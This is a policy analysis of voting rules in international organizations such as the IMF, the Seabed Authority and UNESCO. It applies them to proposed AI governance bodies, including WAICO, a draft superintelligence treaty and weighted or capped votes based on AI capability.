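In April 2025 President Trump ordered the government to speed up licenses and mining permits under the 1980 law. The order made American leadership in seabed minerals official policy (Congressional Research Service, *Seabed Mining in Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction*, 2026). The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied a few days later through an American subsidiary. NOAA, the US ocean agency, found its later combined application for a license and a mining permit complete and scheduled a public hearing for 13 October 2026. Conservation groups had sued two weeks earlier because the agency had not published the relevant documents (Center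 for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). In November the company said it expected a decision by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

*US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, an analysis by the news site Mongabay republished in The Maritime Executive, compared the American claims with the Authority's licenses in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, the part of the Pacific that interests miners most. It found that companies had applied for or received American rights to an area about half as large as the one the Authority had designated for mining activities. Some claims overlap with the Authority's contracts, and others with areas it reserves for future mining and for the benefit of developing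 countries. No other country is known to accept such applications on its own, and commercial mining has not begun anywhere.

The Authority's slowness probably did more than its voting rules to bring this about. A veto could have helped the United States block a mining code it disliked, but not get one adopted. The Authority still has no code, because its Council left it unfinished in March 2026, according to JD Supra's *Deep sea mining in 2026*, and delayed it again in July (Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*). More than 40 governments want a moratorium, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026).

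The 1994 revision contains a way around delay. If a state whose company wants to mine asks for a code, the Council has two years to finish it. If the Council misses that deadline, it must consider a pending application even without a code. Nauru made such a request in 2021 and the Council missed the deadline, but no company has yet submitted a mining application to the Authority. Nobody knows whether this route would have worked for the United States if it had been a member.

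Membership would also have brought obligations. *The plume carries no flag* (Mathlouthi, 2026) argues that customary law already obliges the United States, even as a non-member, to prevent pollution from seabed mining and to assess the damage beforehand. Those duties would not give developing countries the share of the revenue they expected. In 1994 these countries gave up most of their original demands to get universal membership, but the United States, to which they had made the largest concessions, never joined.

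### Where the United States has stayed and where it has left

Since 2025 the United States has left or begun to leave many international bodies. In January 2026 alone, it announced its withdrawal from 66. The table compares some of its choices.

| Body | American vote | American conduct since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IMF | 16.49%, with a veto over major decisions | Has stayed, but had not approved the 2023 quota increase by October 2026 |
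| World Bank's IBRD | 16.05%, with a veto over amendments | Has stayed, and wants lending to China to end |
| IAEA | One of 35 on the Board | Has stayed |
| WTO | Equal, with decisions by consensus | Has stayed, and blocks appeal judges |
| World Health Organization (WHO) | One of 194 | Left in January 2026 |
| UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency | One of 194 | Announced in July 2025 that it would leave at the end of 2026 |
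| International Tropical Timber Organization | Weighted by timber imports, with no veto | Announced its withdrawal in January 2026 |

The contrast between the IMF and the WHO seems to confirm that unequal weight keeps strong states inside. The United States has had cool relations with the IMF and the World Bank but remains in both. Reuters reported in *US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit* (2026) that neither institution's head was invited to the December summit in Miami, which both would normally attend. Bessent also missed their annual meetings in October, citing domestic engagements. An IMF spokesperson said that the fund remained closely engaged with the American authorities. The UN's head was left out of the summit too, according to Fitzgerald and Massoud (2026) in *IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit*, so the missing invitations were not a judgement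 on weighted voting.

But the IMF and the WHO differ in much more than their voting rules. The American quota at the IMF is a financial claim that the United States could draw on, whereas its payments to the WHO, which made up 22 per cent of members' compulsory dues, were money spent. The IMF also helps countries whose stability matters to the American government. When the United States left the WHO, it complained about the handling of the Covid pandemic, the influence of other governments and the size of its payments. The complaint about payments comes close to the argument that members who pay more should have more votes, but the other two would apply under any voting rule.

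UNESCO's record makes the voting rule look even less decisive. The United States left in 1984, returned in 2003, left again in 2018, returned in 2023 and is now leaving for the third time. It had one vote throughout, so changes of president explain the later moves much better than the voting rule does.

Equal votes did contribute to one of these departures. In 2011 UNESCO's members admitted Palestine over American opposition, by 107 votes to 14 with 52 abstentions. US law then required the government to stop paying, and the United States gave the unpaid dues as one of its reasons for leaving in 2018. An American veto would have prevented the dispute. Because this case shows how losing a vote can lead to an exit, it is better evidence for the claim that unequal weight keeps strong states inside than a list of organizations and their voting rules.

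The IAEA and the timber organization do not fit the pattern. The United States stays in the IAEA with an ordinary vote on the Board, but is leaving the timber organization even though votes there are weighted. It seems to stay in organizations where it can block what it most dislikes, or that do something it badly wants done, such as inspecting other countries' nuclear facilities. Extra votes matter less if they secure neither of these.

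China has stayed in the IMF with far fewer votes than the size of its economy would justify. But it also founded the AIIB, so a strong state may respond to having too little weight by building an alternative without leaving.

Unequal weight is also meant to secure compliance, but the IMF offers hardly any evidence about this for the United States. The fund's strict conditions apply to countries that borrow from it, and the United States does not. Its economic advice to other members is not binding. The Seabed Authority, by contrast, would decide what American companies may do. An AI organization that inspected American laboratories would resemble the Authority in this respect, so the IMF's success in keeping the United States as a member may be a poor guide to whether such an organization could do the same.

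### Influence without a vote

The boards of the IMF and the World Bank rarely take formal votes. Much of the bargaining happens before a proposal reaches them, and voting shares do not fully describe who has influence at that stage.

The main account of why strong and weak states both stay in such organizations is the political scientist Randall Stone's *Controlling Institutions* (2011), which argues that the IMF works under two sets of rules. In ordinary cases its staff and board follow the formal procedures, which give many members a say. When a case touches an important American interest, the United States can take over informally, for example by settling the terms of a loan with the fund's management before the other directors see them. Other members tolerate this as long as it remains exceptional, because they want the United States to stay committed, but they would have less reason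 to take part if it intervened all the time. In return, the United States accepts fewer formal votes than its power might justify.

The IMF's loan of about $10 billion to Russia in 1996 fits this account. President Clinton openly supported it a few months before a Russian presidential election, despite Russia's poor record of meeting the fund's conditions. Custom gives powerful states another informal advantage. The head of the IMF has always been a European and the president of the World Bank an American citizen, though neither founding treaty requires it.

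*Politics and IMF Conditionality* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland 2015) looked for such influence beyond single cases, in up to 314 IMF loan programmes with 101 countries between 1992 and 2008. It compared the number of conditions on loans to countries holding a temporary seat on the UN Security Council with the number on loans to other countries. Temporary members have a vote that the IMF's major shareholders may want, and their two-year terms have little to do with how badly they need a loan.

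Countries on the Security Council had about 30 per cent fewer conditions in their programmes, for example 14 instead of 20. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland conclude that major shareholders soften the terms to gain influence in the Council. The design is fairly convincing because seats rotate, but countries compete for them, and the governments that win may differ from others in ways that are hard to measure. The study also cannot show whether shareholders used their votes on the board or put private pressure on the staff.

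The United States does not have enough votes to decide a loan alone, so when it favours particular borrowers, it relies on the agreement of other large shareholders or on informal influence over the staff.

### Consensus in the shadow of the vote

The usual argument is that directors bargain with the likely result of a vote in mind, so the weights matter even if influence is largely informal and votes are rare.

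Suppose 40 of the IMF's 191 members hold 60 per cent of the votes and support a loan that the other 151 oppose. Under weighted voting, the opponents know they would lose a vote, so they ask for a few changes and let the loan through. With one vote per member and a simple majority, the supporters would know they would lose, so they would have to rewrite the proposal or drop it. The minutes might record a consensus in both cases, even though the borrower would get a different result.

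Some backers of loan proposals at the Inter-American Development Bank withdrew them because they expected to lose a vote, which is consistent with this reply. So is the fact that governments spend years negotiating over fractions of a percentage point in quota shares, although they do so partly for prestige. The effect is clearest at the IMF, where no reform has removed the American veto.

The WTO shows the limits of the argument. Its members have equal votes and decide by consensus, yet the United States and the EU have long had far more influence than small economies because other members want access to their markets. Powerful states evidently do not need weighted votes to dominate a negotiation. Equal votes do strengthen weak states, however. A single determined government can hold up a decision at the WTO, as India did with a trade agreement in 2014, whereas a small member such as Tuvalu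 could not do so at the IMF.

Voting weights and informal influence therefore probably work together. The weights determine who has to be consulted, and a member with its own director, a large staff and close contacts with management can have more influence with the same number of votes.

### What the weaker members get

Weaker states have stayed in the IMF despite this. Poland, Czechoslovakia, Cuba and Indonesia left or lost their membership between 1950 and 1965, and only Cuba has not returned. Venezuela announced in 2007 that it would leave, but did not.

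Membership gives these states access to emergency loans that few other lenders would offer. It also gives them some protection as a group, because developing countries together hold well over 30 per cent of the votes, enough to block decisions that need 70 or 85 per cent. Zacher (2001), in *Redesigning the International Financial Architecture*, adds that industrial countries are often reluctant to force decisions on developing ones even when they have the votes, but are more willing to block proposals.

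Staying in the IMF is weak evidence of acceptance, however, since a government that may need a loan has a strong reason to remain. Developing countries have contested their share of the votes, the conditions on loans and the custom of choosing a European to lead the fund. After the financial crisis of 1997 and 1998, several Asian governments remained members but built up large reserves, partly so that they would not have to borrow from the IMF again. Daßler and colleagues found that founding treaties with weighted votes were the most likely to include a right to withdraw, which suggests that small states expect trouble under weighted voting.

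There is little direct evidence on how voting rules affect legitimacy. Forethought summarizes a survey by Panke, Polat and Hohlstein (2022) of people who work at international organizations. Respondents saw an organization as more legitimate if its membership was regional, if it gave access to groups other than states, and if its diplomats deliberated rather than merely bargained. None of these factors concerns vote weighting. Respondents also thought that consensus rules made organizations worse at solving problems. A finance minister who has just had to accept an unpopular loan condition might answer differently from these insiders.

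Forethought lists weighted voting as leading to lower compliance and unanimity to higher, but it bases this on the theory that states have less reason to carry out decisions that others imposed on them. The theory is hard to test because most organizations with weighted votes are lenders or deal in commodities. If borrowers often fail to meet the IMF's conditions, the cause may be the voting rule, or the conditions may be hard to meet.

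Lenders can also enforce decisions in a way that most organizations cannot. The IMF pays out its loans in instalments and can hold back the next one, so a borrower may comply without believing that the decision was fair. An organization that sets safety standards or inspects laboratories has no instalment to withhold, so it would depend more on members' willingness to carry out its decisions. A voting rule that small states tolerate at a bank could therefore cause it more trouble.

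## Voting rules proposed for AI bodies, and what governments accept

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), founded in Shanghai in July 2026, gives every member one vote and no member a veto. China is the only frontier AI state among its founders, so they did not have to settle how many votes China and the United States should each have. Some proposals for bodies with more authority would reserve seats for powerful states or give them more votes.

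### The organization in Shanghai

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the signatories, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. No member of the G7, the group of large advanced economies, signed. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

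By November, China counted 38 founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) and said it hoped more would join (Cao and Sun, 2026, *Foreign Ministry: More Countries Are Welcome to Join the World AI Cooperation Organization*, published by the state news agency Xinhua). Any state that accepts the founding principles may apply, according to Ludovika, a Hungarian university's website. WAICO is therefore meant to be universal, although its founders make up only about a fifth of the UN's members.

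According to the international lawyer Magliveras (2026), the agreement creates two organs, a Council and a Secretariat. The Council includes every member, so it is an assembly despite its name. There is no smaller executive board with seats to reserve. This suits a founder like Kazakhstan, which had trouble qualifying to stand for a seat on the IAEA's Board.

The Council can meet only if two-thirds of all members attend. It must first try to reach consensus, and if that fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting. The table applies these rules to 38 members and assumes that everyone who attends also votes.

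| Members attending | Votes needed | Share of all members | Opponents needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 26 | 68% | 13 |
| 32 | 22 | 58% | 11 |
| 26 | 18 | 47% | 9 |

At the lowest permitted attendance, fewer than half of the members can decide for all of them. Thirteen members can also block every decision by staying away, without openly opposing anything. Magliveras thinks the article containing these rules may cause problems in the organization's early stages. A high quorum is risky for a new body because many members may not yet send representatives regularly.

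China cannot block a decision alone, but it also has influence because it proposed WAICO and hosts the headquarters. Equal votes are also easy for China to accept because none of WAICO's main functions would let other members send inspectors into a Chinese laboratory. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, lists those functions as harmonizing technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software.

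China had not published the agreement creating the World AI Cooperation Organization when Ludovika described the organization soon after the signing. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (2026), part of China's legislature, ratified the agreement on 6 November, making China the first country to do so. On 9 November, China's foreign ministry was still talking about getting the organization running. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month and told its foreign ministry to notify China (Kazakov, 2026).

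### The UN's panel and dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two AI bodies that cannot make binding decisions. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence about AI's risks and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and others together once a year.

The panel has 40 experts, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may have the same nationality or work for the same institution, so the United States and China can have at most four of the 40 places between them, regardless of how much AI research they do. The IAEA, by contrast, guarantees advanced states a minimum number of seats.

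This limit disadvantages the two countries less than it would on a board that made decisions, because the panel's reports may not prescribe policy. The United States still objected strongly, but the General Assembly approved the panel's members by an overwhelming vote in February 2026, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The United States had only one of 193 votes, so it could not stop the appointments.

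The Dialogue is open to all UN members and has two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The General Assembly scheduled its first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. Because the co-chairs summarize the discussion, a government can have its view recorded without majority support, and a majority cannot use the Dialogue to impose a rule on a frontier state.

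### An "IAEA for AI" without a voting rule

People who want stronger international control of AI often cite the IAEA as a model. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need something like it for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They wanted an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how companies deploy their models. They did not say which governments would sit on its board or what majority would be needed to approve an inspection.

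Maas and Villalobos reviewed such proposals the same year for the Institute for Law and AI, in *International AI Institutions*. They sorted them into seven models by what each institution would do, such as building scientific consensus, enforcing restrictions or distributing benefits. This is a sensible way to sort the literature, but it also reflects most proposals' focus on what an AI agency would do, so the review gives readers little idea of who would control one.

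The hardest part of negotiating the IAEA was agreeing on the composition of its board. A proposal for an IAEA for AI that doesn't specify the board's composition leaves that problem for later.

### The draft treaty on superintelligence

One draft treaty specifies voting rules for an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA), which would verify limits on AI development. Each party to the treaty would have one vote in a conference, which would adopt the budget and elect ten of the 15 members of an Executive Council. The ten would be elected for two years, with regard to geography. The other five seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council.

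The five permanent members would each have one vote and no veto. The table shows how the rules would work if all 15 members voted.

| Decision | Votes needed | Opponents needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a challenge inspection | 8 | 8 |
| Appointing or recalling the Director-General | 10 | 6 |
| Other decisions | 8 | 8 |

The five would need three elected members to win an ordinary vote, while the ten elected members could win without any of the five. Even when choosing the Director-General, the five could not block a candidate unless one elected member joined them.

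An inspection would need a majority's approval, so the default would favour the accused state, as under the nuclear test-ban treaty. But the threshold is lower than the treaty's, and a majority as narrow as the one that condemned Iran at the IAEA in 2025 would be just enough.

Losing a vote at the IAEA matters less to Russia and China because they have Security Council vetoes. Those vetoes would protect them less under this treaty, because the Executive Council would itself approve inspections. A frontier state could lose the vote and have to admit inspectors to its own laboratories.

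Basing the five seats on permanent membership of the Security Council includes both the United States and China, and it settles who qualifies without any argument about how to measure AI capability. But it also gives Britain, France and Russia permanent seats for reasons that date from 1945. The Netherlands, whose company ASML makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, would have to win an election, as would any state outside the five that later reached the frontier of AI development.

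Because AI develops quickly, the treaty would let the Director-General immediately change three things if waiting would create a security risk: the limits on the computing power used to train a model, the size of the computer clusters that the treaty covers, and the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The Council would first seek consensus, and if it reached none within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting would decide. Ten members would make a quorum, so six votes could be enough.

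For those 30 days, a frontier state might have to obey a limit that no government had voted for. That would be a large concession, but a slower procedure could leave the agency enforcing limits that companies had already found ways around. Changes to quotas and seats at the IMF and the IAEA have taken years, which is why this faster procedure is the most useful idea in the draft.

Money could cause trouble sooner. Members would pay according to a scale based on the UN's, with a minimum and a maximum. On the UN's current scale, the United States pays 22 per cent of the regular budget and China about 20 per cent. If the limits left those shares unchanged, the two countries would provide over two-fifths of the agency's budget but have two votes between them in the conference that adopts it. A similar mismatch between contributions and votes at the UN provoked the US Congress in 1985.

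### A joint project under American control

A plan linked to Forethought would create a joint project to build advanced AI, modelled on the satellite organization Intelsat, and give members votes in proportion to their equity. The United States would hold a controlling share, so it could pass ordinary decisions alone by simple majority. Its partners could protect themselves only on matters that required a larger majority, as the Europeans did at Intelsat.

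Allocating votes by equity avoids the dispute over which country is most advanced, since each country's stake is recorded. It also suits a technology built mostly by companies. The American member of Intelsat was a private company, Comsat, so a joint AI project could probably include private investors too.

Whether the United States would want partners is less certain. Forethought notes that the United States could have built a satellite system alone but gave up some control to get the public relations benefits of an international organization. An American government that saw AI mainly as a source of military power might value those benefits less. Partners would be paying into a project they could not direct, but they might accept this to get access to the technology and a share of the revenue, particularly if they had no realistic chance of developing the technology themselves.

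The greater difficulty is China. When Intelsat began, the United States was far ahead of other countries in commercial satellites, so a country that stayed out had no alternative. China builds AI systems close to the best American ones and would be very unlikely to invest in a project that its main rival controlled. If China stayed out, the project's voting rule would not bind it, and members that agreed to slow down would need a separate agreement with China to do so safely.

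### Other weights and other forms

Another proposal would weight votes by population and GDP. Unlike a measure of AI capability, both are public figures that governments already use, population in the EU Council and GDP in the IMF's formula. If the two counted equally, China would have slightly more weight than the United States, and India would have far more than it does at the IMF. The United States would have good reason to resist counting population, because India and China would gain most from it. Neither measure shows whether a country has any advanced AI, so a small state with an important laboratory or chip factory would have very little say.

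The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, proposed a framework convention on global AI challenges in 2024 to share the benefits of AI, reduce its global risks and make legitimate collective decisions about its future. Under a framework convention, governments first agree on general commitments and then add detailed protocols. Each protocol binds only the states that join it, so a state doesn't need a veto to protect itself from one it dislikes.

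This makes a convention much easier to join than an organization that can bind outvoted members. It also lets the country that most needs restraining stay out of a protocol. Governments could choose a different voting rule for each protocol, for example equal votes on sharing research and a stricter rule on inspections, but they would have to negotiate each one.

These designs differ in whom they would admit. WAICO, the UN's Dialogue and CIGI's convention are meant for all states. The superintelligence treaty would also need to include all states to stop dangerous projects everywhere. The Intelsat-style project is closer to a club, whose members could offer outsiders access to AI services without giving them control.

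O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) describes what such a club might offer. The United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely, and use their hold on the chip supply to stop outsiders from undercutting the rules. States outside the club would get some of the gains in return for accepting limits. The arrangement could work without giving these states a vote, but they would depend on the members to keep their promises. Developing countries insisted on half the seats on the ozone fund's committee partly because they did not want to rely on donors' goodwill.

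### What the main governments have accepted

The US government has objected to international authority over AI as such, not just to having too few votes. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. Its objection to the scientific panel five months later fits this view, since the panel cannot regulate anyone.

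Extra votes might therefore do less to persuade the United States to join than they did at Bretton Woods. They could protect it from rules it disliked, but a government that sees no need for an organization gains nothing from the power to block its decisions. The United States refused to join the Seabed Authority even though it would have had a guaranteed Council seat and a veto over the mining rules. A joint project under American control would answer the American objection better, since it would extend American influence and leave American companies free of foreign regulators.

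China, by contrast, presents itself as a supporter of equal participation. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) as based on "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits". Cao and Sun reported that in November the ministry said the organization would focus on practical cooperation with developing countries and on building their capacity. The Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily complained in *Action Matters Most in Global AI Governance* (2026) that developing countries were severely under-represented in global AI governance.

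These statements are weak evidence that China would accept equal votes in an organization with power over its laboratories. China has a veto in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) and the Security Council, where more is at stake. It has accepted an equal vote in WAICO, where losing a vote would do it little harm and where most members are countries whose support it wants. China would be much less comfortable with an equal vote in an inspection agency that included the United States and its allies.

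Developing countries have good reason to complain about exclusion. In 2024 a UN advisory body looked at seven international AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Only the G7 countries took part in all seven, while 118 countries, mostly developing ones, took part in none. WAICO, by contrast, has many developing members and none from the G7. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), by SESEC, a European standardization project in China, calls WAICO a counterpart to the Global Partnership on AI, a group linked to the OECD.

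Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership at the launch and said that WAICO could become a leading institution, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His praise does not show what other developing countries think, and most of them are not among the 38 founders. The developing countries that did sign have shown they will join a body with equal votes. They have not had to say whether they would accept unequal votes in return for American membership, the bargain developing countries faced in most of the older organizations.

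Britain has mostly worked through summits that end in voluntary statements. At its Bletchley Park summit in 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. In February 2025, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration, which China signed. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security.

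Neither choice commits Britain for or against unequal votes, since nobody votes on a summit declaration. The superintelligence treaty would give Britain a permanent seat because it has one on the Security Council, whereas a ranking of AI developers might put it well behind the United States and China. Britain therefore has an interest in basing seats on Security Council membership, and so does France.

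### Who has to agree, and who should have a say

At the launch of WAICO, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and called for every nation to have "a seat at the table". A dangerous AI system could affect nearly everyone, so on this view everyone should have a say in the rules.

The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people. If an American company took a risk that threatened everyone equally, Americans would bear about 4 per cent of the expected deaths but collect a much larger share of the profits. Even a US government that cared deeply about its own citizens could therefore allow more risk than the rest of the world would choose. China, with about 17 per cent of the world's people, would face a milder form of the same problem.

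The opposing view is that an agreement protects nobody unless the states able to stop the danger accept it. If 190 countries voted to halt a training project and the country where it was running refused, the vote would not make the 190 any safer. An organization that regularly outvoted the frontier states might also drive them out and lose any access it had to their laboratories. Those who hold this view can accept that giving those states more power is unfair and still prefer it to a fair organization without the United States or China.

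Neither argument settles how votes should be allocated. Being affected by AI does not by itself justify one vote per state, which would give Tuvalu's ten thousand people as much say as India's 1.4 billion. Taken literally, that argument supports allocating votes by population, which hardly any small state wants, even among those that complain most about the great powers.

The argument from capability has a similar problem, because states that do not build AI can also stop it. Countries that supply advanced chips, or the machines for making them, could slow a project by withholding exports. Taiwan makes most of the most advanced chips but is not a UN member, and many governments would refuse to take part alongside it as a state. Tying influence to capability could also give governments that want more votes another reason to build more powerful systems, which is the behaviour the organization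 was meant to restrain.

The two sides disagree most when the frontier states agree with one another. Suppose the United States and China both want to let their companies deploy a system that most other governments think is unsafe. Those who put capability first would have to let the deployment go ahead, because the only states able to prevent it do not want to. Those who put the affected first would want the other governments to be able to stop it, but would still need a way to make two nuclear powers comply.

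The disagreement is smaller when the frontier states distrust each other, because each may then want a neutral agency to inspect the other's laboratories. Other countries could supply the inspectors and the votes to authorize their visits, so the United States and China would have a practical reason to give those countries a say.

Governments may find it easier to settle such questions before they know exactly who will gain. Forethought points out that the founders of the Seabed Authority wanted to prevent conflict over seabed mining before the mining became possible. It is largely too late to do the same for AI, because governments already know that the United States and China are ahead.

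## What the rules would do when two or three states hold the capability

An organization that gave extra weight to AI powers would first need to measure each country's AI capability. Researchers have published several estimates, and whether China would get a veto would depend on which one the organization used.

### What to count

Most estimates count computing capacity, meaning the specialized chips that companies use to train and run AI models. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, includes a count based on customs records. By that count, 72 per cent of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

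China's share is smaller when capacity is counted by owner. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70 per cent of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, and all Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and any capacity rented abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by then. The world total was equivalent to about 20 million H100s, so including the smuggled chips would raise China's share to roughly 8 per cent.

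*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) instead looked at where large computer clusters are, and found that the United States had about 75 per cent of their computing performance and China 15 per cent. This estimate is the least reliable of these figures because its data covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's capacity.

The gap is much smaller if one counts models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 95 notable models from 2025, of which 50 were American, 30 Chinese and five South Korean. The count gives equal weight to every model that Epoch AI's staff judged notable, so one from a minor company counts as much as the best in the world.

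The table shows what would happen if an organization used each measure as its voting weights.

| Measure | United States | China | Could the US pass a simple majority alone? | Could China alone block at 85 per cent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips by destination, since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | Yes | No |
| Chips by owner, end of 2025 | Over 70% | Just over 5% | Yes | No |
| Large clusters by location, 2025 | About 75% | 15% | Yes | On the borderline |
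| Notable models, 2025 | 53% | 32% | Yes | Yes |

China would prefer votes to be weighted by number of models. It would do even better if they were weighted by research output, since it leads in AI publications, citations and patents, and produced 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024.

Weighting votes by how well each country's models perform on tests would make the United States and China nearly equal. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) put the lead of the best American model at 2.7 per cent in March 2026. But testers disagree. Bloomberg Intelligence, a market research service, put the lead at about 9 per cent in May and 3 per cent by early October, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

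Other researchers measure the gap in months. CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre, found that V4, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was about eight months behind the American frontier. On the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to report, the gap was about two months. Some of CAISI's tests were not public, which makes it harder for a developer to prepare a model for them, but neither organization is neutral. It also isn't clear how anyone would convert a gap of eight months into votes.

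If votes were allocated by AI chip production, Taiwan would rank ahead of both the United States and China and could pass any decision alone. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, and its share of the wider contract chipmaking market reached 72.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan. China's production is small by comparison. Epoch AI expects China's main chip designer, Huawei, to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026.

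### The companies behind the national figures

Governments would cast the votes, but companies hold most of the capability. Companies made 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, while universities made one without a company's help. Google has about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity, nearly five times as much as all Chinese companies combined. If companies voted in proportion to their computing capacity, Google could veto any decision that needed 85 per cent of the vote.

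A country's total AI capacity is also a poor guide to who can build the best models. Epoch AI found that most AI capacity probably does not go to the leading developers. Anthropic and OpenAI rent almost all of their capacity from larger companies.

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whereas dozens of Chinese companies build competitive models. The food-delivery company Meituan joined them in June 2026, and by the end of that month its model was among the three most used on the marketplace OpenRouter. If the United States accepted a limit, it would mainly have to enforce it on three companies. China would have to supervise many more, including some that outsiders had not thought of as AI developers, although its government also has more control over its companies.

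### Weighted votes

Suppose an organization has 193 members, as many as the UN. Country A has 70 votes, B has 20, C has 4 and the other 190 members have 6 between them. This is close to the distribution of chips, except that B has about twice as many votes as China would get.

At a simple majority, A decides everything alone. At a threshold of 85 per cent, A and B each have a veto, and with 90 votes together they can pass anything they agree on. C and the other 190 members have no power, because they have only 10 votes combined and blocking takes more than 15. On the Banzhaf index, A and B each have half of the power.

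The IMF uses the same threshold, but no IMF member has a voting share nearly as large as A's. If votes were weighted by AI capability, this threshold would leave decisions to two states.

A lower threshold would make B less important. A can reach any threshold up to 80 without B, because C and the others have 10 votes.

| Votes needed | What it takes to pass a decision | Members with a veto |
|---|---|---|
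| 51 | A alone | A |
| 75 | A with B, or with 5 votes from C and the others | A |
| 80 | A with B, or with C and all the others | A |
| 85 | A and B | A and B |
| 92 | A, B and 2 more votes | A and B |

At a threshold of 75, small members would have bargaining power. If the 190 voted as a bloc, their 6 votes would give them as much power as B gets from its 20, since either could supply the votes A lacked. But B would have no veto, and a country in China's position would be unlikely to join an organization in which its main rival could pass major decisions by winning over a few dozen small states.

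Basic votes would change little. If they made up 5.5 per cent of the total, as they do at the IMF, A would have 66.2 per cent and B 18.9 per cent. Their combined 85.1 per cent would still be just enough to pass any decision.

The founders could give basic votes a larger share of the total. With an 85 per cent threshold, however, B would lose its veto once that share reached about 26 per cent, while A would keep its majority, and could decide ordinary matters alone, until the share reached about 29 per cent. To end A's majority and preserve B's veto, the founders would also have to raise the threshold.

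A cap on A's votes works better. Suppose the rules limit A to 49 per cent of the votes and divide the excess among the other members in proportion to the votes they already hold.

| Rule | A | B | C | Other 190 | What passes a simple majority | Who can block alone at 85 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 70 | 20 | 4 | 6 | A alone | A or B |
| 5.5% basic votes | 66.2 | 18.9 | 3.8 | 11.1 | A alone | A or B |
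| 30% basic votes | 49.2 | 14.2 | 3.0 | 33.7 | A with B, C or a few others | A |
| Cap of 49% on A | 49 | 34 | 6.8 | 10.2 | A with B, C or some others | A or B |

Under the cap, A and B together have 83 per cent of the votes, so they need another 2 points for major decisions. C and the rest can provide these, which gives them some power. The wording of a cap matters, though. If the rules cut A to 40 votes and cancelled the other 30, only 70 votes would remain and A would still have 57 per cent of them.

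A would give up the power to pass ordinary decisions alone but keep its veto over major ones. The other members could defeat it on ordinary matters only if nearly all of them voted together. A still needs a reason to make even this seemingly modest concession, because it can already regulate its own companies without any organization. But it cannot bind B, and B has no reason to accept decisions that A makes alone. So the cap makes sense for A only if it wants B's companies under common rules enough to share control over its own.

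The United States accepted a similar limit at Intelsat, but it had no serious competitor then.

### Designated seats

A board seat avoids most of the trouble with measurement because the founders only need to know which countries lead. The United States and China lead in counts of both chips and notable models. Deciding which country should come third is much harder. South Korea was third in notable models in 2025 but had only a tenth as many as the United States.

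On a board of 35 with one vote each, two frontier states would have 5.7 per cent of the votes and three would have 8.6 per cent. An ordinary decision would need 18 votes if everyone voted, so the other members could easily pass one against them. A two-thirds requirement would help them only a little, because blocking a decision would take 12 members and three frontier states would therefore need nine allies.

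A smaller board doesn't solve this. Three states could block a two-thirds decision alone only on a board of eight or fewer, and two states only on a board of five or fewer. An organization open to every country is unlikely to accept a board of five with two seats reserved for those states.

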